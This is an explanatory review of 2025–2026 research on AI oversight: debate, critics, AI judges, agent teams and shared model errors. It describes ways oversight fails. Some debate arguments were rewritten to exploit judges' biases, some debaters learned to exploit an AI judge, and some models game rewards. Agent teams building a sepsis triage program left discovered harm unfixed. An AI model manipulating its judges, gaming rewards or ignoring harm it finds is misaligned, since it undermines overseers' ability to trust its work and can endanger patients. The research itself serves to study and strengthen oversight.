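Comparing debate with a single adviser can also make debate look better than it is. In a *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges do worse with a consultant than with a debate when researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes such a consultant is right 50 per cent of the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses its own answer. If it is right in 75 per cent of cases, the judge can match that accuracy by always believing it, which makes open consultancy much harder for debate to outperform.

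In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple aids against that bias. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which was right 75 per cent of the time. People who only chatted with the model scored 69 per cent, while those who also saw a one-turn debate, with an argument for each answer, scored 73 per cent. Both groups would have done at least as well by copying the model's answers.

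In the main experiment, 106 people had more time. They answered 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each, knowing that it was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list got 73 per cent right, and those without it got 74 per cent.

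In both groups, people grew more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation. The list was little help in finding such evidence. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39 per cent of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues did not test longer debates, and they warn against drawing conclusions about oversight in general. They also reanalysed a 2022 study in which people working with a model beat both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, people may have scored higher by answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy raises the score without catching any of the model's errors on questions that people can't answer.

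### Which judges benefit from a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer both before and after a debate. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The AI judges in this table had no belief imposed on them.

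| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People judged more accurately after reading debates between two copies of one model, so assigning AI systems opposite sides can help even when they don't have opposite error tendencies. However, their final accuracy was not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the debate group had started 10 points below the group with a single adviser. With roughly 80 to 90 judges in each group, the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance, so the improvement within the debate group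 is better evidence that debate helps.

Most of the AI judges could already answer most questions correctly, so the debates had less room to improve their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about a subject, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after it read the debate. When it was given a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent. The debates seem to have reinforced whatever view this judge started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under a false belief instead rose from 4 to 20 per cent.

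Judges can also discuss a debate among themselves before they decide. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 25.8 per cent of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 17.7 per cent of the time. This is evidence against the idea that the truth is easier to defend, at least among copies of the same model.

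Panels of different models reversed the pattern. In panels of seven, correct judges in the minority abandoned their answer 11.1 per cent of the time, while mistaken ones switched to the correct answer 27.8 per cent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58 to 64 per cent, but lowered that of panels of seven copies from 51 to 48 per cent. Both kinds of panel contained opposed beliefs, but only the mixed panels combined different models. The mixed panels also had varied personas and included models that were more accurate to begin with, so the benefit may not come from model differences alone. Still, this is some of the best evidence that using different models makes discussion safer.

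### Critics that choose their own side

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, and a copy of it acted as critic. The critic was not assigned a side, so it could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Because the critic could endorse a wrong solution, this design exposes blind spots that the proposer and critic share.

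The critic helped in three of the five pairings of a strong model with a weak judge. In those three, the judge's F1 score, averaged so that right and wrong solutions counted equally, was 7 to 16 points higher than when the judge heard only from the proposer. Most of the gain came from a drop of 7 to 10 points in the false-accept rate, while the false-reject rate stayed about the same. A second adviser that argued for its own solution did not produce the same gain on the programming problems, so the benefit did not come from extra computing alone.

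Copies were useful critics because checking was easier for them than solving. Models that solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems judged solutions correctly 76 to 91 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining errors were endorsements of wrong solutions, as one would expect if proposer and critic share some misconceptions.

The two failures show that a critic also needs to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In both, the critic was no better, and the judges stopped checking for themselves once they had a critic. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when it had one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

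In 94 to 99 per cent of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who also read the rebuttals. A single good objection was therefore usually enough to decide the verdict. This result does not show whether rebuttals help when developers use debate to train models.

The experiment also happened to test opposite leans. When judging without any arguments, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many right answers, whereas Gemini 3 Flash was lenient. The critics on these puzzles mostly erred by accepting too much, so their lean was opposite to Claude's and the same as Gemini's. Compared with the proposer's argument alone, adding a critic gained Claude 15.7 points and Gemini 14.0. With 120 puzzles and one pairing of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the result fits the view that a critic's ability to tell right answers from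 wrong ones matters more than the direction of its lean.

A judge can reach the correct verdict without finding the real fault. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects flawed solutions in which experts have marked the errors, partly because most studies of debate and critique score only the verdict. It includes arguments that rightly reject a program but blame the wrong part of it. A critic that wins with such an argument will not reliably catch other bad programs.

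### Judges who respond to style

Debate also depends on what persuades the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote AI debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. Different versions used needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or whatever the judge had heard first. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and chose the suspect they thought was guilty.

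The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. It did so whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself, although all four estimates were in the same direction. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a random sample of manipulative arguments would probably have less effect.

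Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not be the cause, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the first two may have been easier. The two figures average 52 per cent, so the judges did little better overall than if they had picked between the two suspects at random.

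Giving the debaters opposed goals doesn't protect against such a weakness, since both sides can exploit it. The danger would grow if developers trained debaters to win, because training would reward whatever sways the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a recent study in which training through debate reduced a model's tendency to game its rewards, but also another in which the debaters learned to exploit the AI judge.

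Directing judges towards evidence may help. In Liu's study, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. But participants chose their own focus, so the difference may reflect more careful readers or easier stories.

### Teams of copies

Most AI agents that work together share a goal, unlike debaters, who compete. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than 1,000 dollars a patient.

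No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each, for an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between missing cases and spending more, and teams chose to miss more cases. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

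Srinivasan and colleagues tried several forms of mutual criticism. In some teams, every programmer had a personal reviewer. In others, the programmers reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everyone, and no part of the program was finished until a reviewer approved it. Other teams had reviewers instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

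Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. This agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out at the start what safety required.

The researchers explain the gap by *diffusion of responsibility*, the social psychology term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often. When they found harm, they more often left it alone or passed it to someone else. The next table compares each arrangement with an ordinary team, averaged over five models. The last column shows the difference that remains after accounting for testing the program, finding harm and trying to fix it.

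| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | After allowing for testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The lead's benefit nearly disappears in the last column, which suggests that it came from getting someone to look at the evidence and act on it. The document's benefit hardly changes. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made agents more cautious. This amounts to moving a threshold, since a program can catch more cases by treating more people. However, the AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels.

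The combination again did best on a second programming task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. But Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less well.

All the agents in a team were copies of one Claude model, and no reviewer had an opposed role, so the experiment doesn't test pairs with opposite error tendencies. It does show that a critic can fail to make the decisive check, as many verifiers in TeamBench did. Adding a second reviewer with different error tendencies wouldn't solve this if neither reviewer ran the finished program.

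### Reviewers from the same family and from another

If copies of a model share blind spots, a model from another company should catch errors that a copy would miss. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems, then reviewed its own programs and the other model's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit either the original program or a corrected one.

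| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Claude improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but GPT-5.5 made Claude's worse, so a difference between models was not enough to make review helpful. Claude, the stronger programmer, was the better reviewer of either model's work, and no pair beat Claude working alone. GPT-5.5 also fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong drafts when it reviewed them, so many of its errors were lapses that another copy of the same model could catch.

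Breaking a correct draft is the reviewer's equivalent of a false reject. GPT-5.5 broke 12 per cent of Claude's correct programs and fixed no more of Claude's wrong ones than Claude itself did. With only ten wrong drafts to fix, the study provides little evidence about whether the two models miss different errors. Testing both the original and the revision before replacing the original would presumably prevent some of the damage.

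*When Does a Second Model Help?* measures those blind spots more directly. Its test used 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two separate reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7 per cent, or 21 fewer errors.

Some of that advantage came from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer. On the 145 errors where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The test may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because a program matched the reviewers' comments to Korean descriptions of the errors and Claude had written 20 of its 30 reviews in English.

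Reviews by different models overlapped less than two reviews by Claude. On average, two Claude reviews shared 52 per cent of the planted errors that either found, while a Claude review and one by another company's model shared between 37 and 46 per cent. But what the models caught was still far from independent. In the main comparison, Claude found 37 per cent of the planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 43 per cent, and together they found 57 per cent. Independent reviewers with the same individual rates would together have found 64 per cent.

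Reviewers from other companies all beat Claude at reviewing the tutorials, but Claude did best on code, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. A designer could give each reviewer the kind of work it handles best, but as with forced diversity in software, that requires knowing where each reviewer is weak.

A reviewer's strictness can also come from how it works. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs and could run them. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. In 168 reviews, it replaced the program with its own corrected version before running anything, then rejected the original.

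Suppose this reviewer were paired with a lenient partner that accepts 90 per cent of correct programs and 20 per cent of faulty ones, with errors independent of the agent's, and a program passed if either accepted it. The pair would recover about 23 of the 26 correct programs but let through about 31 faulty ones. Telling the agent to run the original program first would address the habit directly and might recover some of the correct programs without letting those faulty ones through.

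## Is training making AI errors more alike?

Two checkers that miss different flaws can cover for each other only while that difference lasts. Companies keep retraining and replacing their models, often using similar text and sometimes one another's outputs, so checkers that complement each other now may later share most of their mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied whether models' mistakes are becoming more alike and how similarity affects models that judge or train one another.

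### Measuring shared mistakes

To compare models of different accuracy, Goel and colleagues devised CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which measures how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average chance that both models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question. If the models give probabilities, the calculation multiplies their two probabilities for each option and adds up the products. Expected agreement is what independent models would reach. If they give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has k options, it is:

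a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (k − 1)

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option.

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right, always committing fully to one answer. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3, or 0.653. They are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10. If they choose the same wrong option on six of those 10, their observed agreement is 0.76 and their CAPA is 0.31. If they always choose different wrong options, their CAPA is 0.13. An older measure called error consistency, which ignores which wrong option a model picks, gives 0.375 in both cases. For yes-or-no verdicts, the two measures are identical.

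A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. But the formula assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. One plausible wrong option can therefore raise CAPA even if the models have little else in common.

### How similarity affects judging and training

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B got 51 per cent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 per cent.

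Judges generally passed more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and pass rate averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. A judge without an answer key will tend to pass wrong answers it would also have given, so the correlation need not reflect favouritism.

Familiar wording may also matter. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families chose between pairs of answers written by other models. The study compared the support each family's answers received from that family's judge and from the other three, which kept answer quality fixed. Support from the same-family judge was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher, and controlling for human verdicts on quality did not reduce the effect. Text from a judge's own family was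 also easier for it to predict, and controlling for this shrank the estimated family effect by 61 per cent.

Differences between models help in training too. In *weak-to-strong* training, a small model (the supervisor) labels examples and a larger one (the student) learns from them. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, Goel and colleagues found that this raised the student's accuracy from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent on average, above the supervisor's 79.2. The student gained more when the two models' mistakes were less similar, with a correlation between similarity and gain of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy.

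The supervisor passed on knowledge that the student lacked. The weak-to-strong student was right on 42 per cent of the test questions that the supervisor got right but a version of the student trained on the true answers got wrong. It was right on about 12 per cent of the questions that both the supervisor and that version got wrong. But similarity varied mainly from task to task, so the result doesn't show that choosing a more different supervisor would help on a given task. The researchers also dropped some weaker supervisors that had made students worse on some tasks.

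### Are better models more alike?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on two large sets of questions, and in all 14 subjects of one set. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more wrong answers.

The leaderboard compares weak models with strong ones rather than following models over time. Weak models' errors may look different from one another partly because the models guess. *ADAGE* (2026) tested models on analogies in several languages. In Amharic, where the models scored little better than chance, their errors were spread almost evenly over the types of wrong option. In Arabic, errors fell more often on options close to the right answer, most clearly among the most capable models. Once models are capable enough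 to favor the same wrong option, their CAPA will rise.

Errors can also become more alike without any new shared mistakes. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes individual errors faster than common ones. The next table shows the effect this would have on a hypothetical pair of checkers that always fail together on 4 per cent of cases and fail independently on the rest.

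| | Before improvement | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which both always fail | 4% | 4% |
| Each checker's failure rate on other cases | 15% | 5% |
| Each checker's overall error rate | 18.4% | 8.8% |
| Cases on which both are wrong | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Error correlation | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Chance that the second is wrong when the first is | 33% | 48% |

The error correlation more than doubles, yet the pair lets fewer mistakes through. The second checker goes from catching two-thirds of the first one's errors to catching about half. A rising correlation therefore shows that adding a second checker helps less than it used to, but not that the pair has become more dangerous.

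### Hard questions and wrong labels

The table would look the same if the 4 per cent were questions with wrong answer keys. In that case, after the improvement, both checkers would actually be wrong on only about 0.24 per cent of cases, and their actual errors would be independent. The trend could therefore partly reflect which questions are left once models have learned to answer the rest.

To check whether hard questions explain the trend, Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models got them right. Similarity was about the same at every level, rising slightly for the hardest questions. This is good evidence that difficulty isn't the main explanation. It is weaker evidence against faulty answer keys, because mislabelled questions would end up in the hardest group, where the rise appeared.

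When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed questions with suspect answer keys, the models' shared error barely changed. But a single answer from any of their models was within the right order of magnitude at most 34 per cent of the time, so real errors far outnumbered faulty keys. The result could be different for highly accurate models.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) controlled for question difficulty across 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each pair, they measured a question's difficulty by how many of the other 16 models missed it, and estimated each model's chance of failing at that difficulty. Some pairs, including pairs from different companies, failed together significantly more often than they would have if their errors at that difficulty were independent. In a second test,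 they found more shared wrong answers than tempting answer options would explain.

A judge's approvals of a model's answers also tended to be less reliable the more errors the two shared, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. But the method can't show whether the whole field is converging. If every model shared a misconception, the affected questions would count as difficult, and the misconception wouldn't appear in the results.

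In other studies of current models, better models were not always more alike. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models trick questions about everyday situations. The five most similar pairs were all made up of weaker models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. Accuracy may explain part of this, because the study measured similarity by the share of questions that both models failed, which is low for any model that seldom fails. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored ten models on 62 questions. Among the models with low fidelity scores, the patterns of scores across questions had an average correlation of 0.84 after allowing for question difficulty.

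None of these studies applies one measure to successive generations of models, so they don't show whether similarity has kept rising since 2025. Differences between current models are still somewhat useful. Chen compared three models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. The mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average in a test where the correlation between different models' errors was 0.42. On mathematics problems, where the correlation was 0.59, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

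### Similar answers to open questions

Models may also give similar responses when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. Each of the 25 answered 100 of these requests 50 times. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of phone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

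*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that the original study compared these scores only with scores for answers to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score highly even if their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceeded 0.8, a level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Without human answers for comparison, nobody can say whether that extra similarity is unusual. The critics also found that answers about time were among the least varied across 12 topics, and that changing the prompt made answers more diverse.

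Similar ideas are weak evidence of similar mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* found that models whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer failures, after controlling for its compression-based measure of similarity. A designer therefore can't choose a partner for a checker just by finding a model that answers creative questions differently.

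### What could make errors converge

Shared web text is the most obvious possible cause of similar errors, because most language models learn from much of the same public writing. Spiro lists shared training data, preference training and similar architectures as possible reasons for models' shared forecasting errors, but did not test any of them. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models of the same family shared errors no more clearly than models of different families, which would fit a cause common to all developers.

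Goel and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and their results suggest that web text does not fully explain why models make similar errors. *Instruction tuning* is the part of post-training in which a model learns to follow requests. The table gives the CAPA for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer, the design that most language models use.

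| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Falcon3 Mamba | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The base models had little similarity beyond chance, and every pair became more alike after tuning. The researchers suggest that similar tuning data could explain this, but tuning may also have made the models better at exams. They conclude that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ. But the tuned Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the tuned Falcon3 transformer was.

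Training on other models' outputs, known as distillation, is a more direct route to similar errors. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that developers already train on the outputs of strong competitors. The clearest demonstration comes from particle physics. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), small models learned to classify sprays of particles by imitating a large model. Two students with different architectures ended up making almost the same predictions. Compared with training without distillation, the students made somewhat more mistakes on the background cases that the teacher wrongly accepted, but far fewer on the others. Distillation can thus improve two models while making them more alike.

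With language models, what a student model inherits from its teacher depends on the training method. In one test in *ErrOPD* (2026), the teacher put an invented item code at a particular place in 18.5 per cent of its lists. Penalising the student for missing things the teacher might write made it much more likely to depart from the real code there, but barely more likely to write the invented one. Penalising it for writing things the teacher would not made such departures slightly less likely. Students may pick up biases in the same way. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models trained on a reasoning model's outputs gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for ordinary instruction-tuned models.

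*Similar reward signals and graders* could spread errors without copying. If two developers train their models with the same AI grader, both models are rewarded for any bad work the grader passes. If the grader also prefers text like its own, as Awuni and colleagues found for models of the same family, both models would learn to write more like it. The evidence is indirect. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models, but they did not separate the effect of graders from that of tuning data.

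*Selection on the same benchmarks* has even less direct evidence. The argument is that developers compare candidate versions on the same public tests and release the one that scores best, so mistakes the tests don't cover survive in every company's models after the penalised ones are gone. This would produce the pattern in the table of shared and separate errors. Researchers could test this by checking whether models overlap more on kinds of mistake that the popular benchmarks leave out.

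### When strictness differs but blind spots merge

Models can become more alike in which cases they get wrong while still differing in how strict they are. Cho and Koshiyama's comparison of base and chat models suggests that developers' choices in post-training can make some model families stricter and others more lenient. Yet post-training also seems to make their mistakes more similar.

In the earlier example of 900 good outputs and 100 bad ones, suppose that retraining makes the bad outputs missed by the strict and lenient checkers overlap as much as possible without changing either checker's error rates. The number of bad outputs that get past both rises from 1.5 to 5. A team that monitored only each checker's false-accept and false-reject rates would not notice this increase. The checkers would also disagree less often, which might look like progress.

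CAPA could also be falsely reassuring here. It rises from about zero to only 0.19, because two checkers with such different error rates can't agree much more than that. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the error correlation by the highest value the two error rates allow. For the bad outputs in this example, their measure rises from 0 to 1.

The problem is much easier to repair if the checkers become alike only in how strict they are. If both became too strict but kept different blind spots, the designer could move their thresholds back.

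### Training a pair on each other's verdicts

Developers could remove a useful difference between two checkers by training one on the other's verdicts. Suppose the lenient checker learns to reproduce the strict one's verdicts exactly. It now passes 5 of the 100 bad outputs instead of 30. But the strict checker passes the same 5, so the pair catches no more bad outputs than the strict checker does alone, and the lenient checker no longer passes good work that the strict one wrongly rejects.

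Training only on cases where the two checkers agree leaves out the cases where one could have corrected the other, and it reinforces any mistake they share. If the developer repeated the process, each round would add more shared mistakes to the labels.

In practice, the student imitates its supervisor incompletely. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor labelled correctly but that a version of the student trained on true answers got wrong. After weak-to-strong training, the student got 59 per cent of these right among its training examples and 42 per cent among new questions. A single round of training would therefore probably leave some of a pair's differences in place, both useful and harmful.

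Letting the checkers discuss cases before labelling them wouldn't necessarily improve the labels. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of model copies debate their numerical estimates for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93 per cent, but the error that the copies shared on each question hardly changed. Training models on the final answers would teach them to agree without making them more accurate.

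### Keeping a pair different

The most direct protection is to train the checkers on separate data. One might learn from experts' reviews of finished work and the other from records of failures discovered later. Neither should learn from the other's verdicts or from a shared grader. Separate data can't undo overlap from earlier training, and Goel and colleagues describe making a model less similar to others without harming its abilities as an open challenge.

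A developer could also reward useful differences during training. Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed a method of this kind for groups of neural networks in the 1990s, called *negative correlation learning*. Each network tries to reduce its own error but gets credit for differing from the group's average:

penalty = (estimate − truth)² − λ × (estimate − group average)²

The number λ sets how much the difference counts. Suppose the truth is 10 and two networks estimate 12 and 14, so their average is 13. With λ at 1, their penalties are 4 − 1 = 3 and 16 − 1 = 15. The mean penalty is 9, which equals the squared error of the averaged estimate. Training then improves the average directly, even if the individual estimates get worse.

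That is a drawback if anyone uses the estimates separately. If the correct value is 10, two networks that estimate 4 and 16 get no penalty on their mean, although each is off by 6. For checkers that give yes-or-no verdicts, a safer version would give the second checker extra reward for being right on cases that the first gets wrong. If the second checker were rewarded only for disagreeing, it could earn the reward by rejecting work at random. Either version needs correct labels, and a method that worked on small networks may not work on language models.

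Checks that don't use AI avoid much of the problem. In the banking example, a short program can test whether the valuation cell contains a formula or a typed number. The program shares no training data with either model, and retraining them will not change its result. But it checks only for faults that someone has thought to specify, and if an AI system writes the program, that system may build in its own misunderstanding of the task.

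Whatever the designer does, the pair needs periodic testing on new labelled cases. Old cases may have entered the models' training data, so both checkers could do well on them and still miss the same errors elsewhere. Kuai and colleagues likewise warn against treating measured overlap as a permanent property of models. Each round of testing would need about 400 bad outputs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in shared false accepts from 1.5 to 5 per cent.

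Checks that don't need labels can fill some of the gaps between rounds. Gorbett and colleagues show each model a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. After correction for the models' general tendency to say yes, this method revealed 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors in their written verdicts. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Training a checker to be consistent can therefore hide shared errors from this method without removing them.

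The researchers also trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that two models had both accepted. When shown one shared error and one correct acceptance, it rated the error as more suspicious 82 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but only 64 to 66 per cent on new datasets (chance is 50 per cent). The compression measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* needs no labels either. More diverse pairs shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested, but the average correlation was only −0.22, so the measure is better used to choose which pairs to test than to replace testing.

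Measuring how much models' errors overlap may be more useful for deciding whether to replace a partner than for adjusting its vote. With three judges, Kuai and colleagues raised accuracy from 84.7 per cent under majority voting to 88.1 per cent by giving more accurate judges more weight. Reducing the weight of judges that shared errors with one another or with the model under review raised it only to 88.2 per cent.
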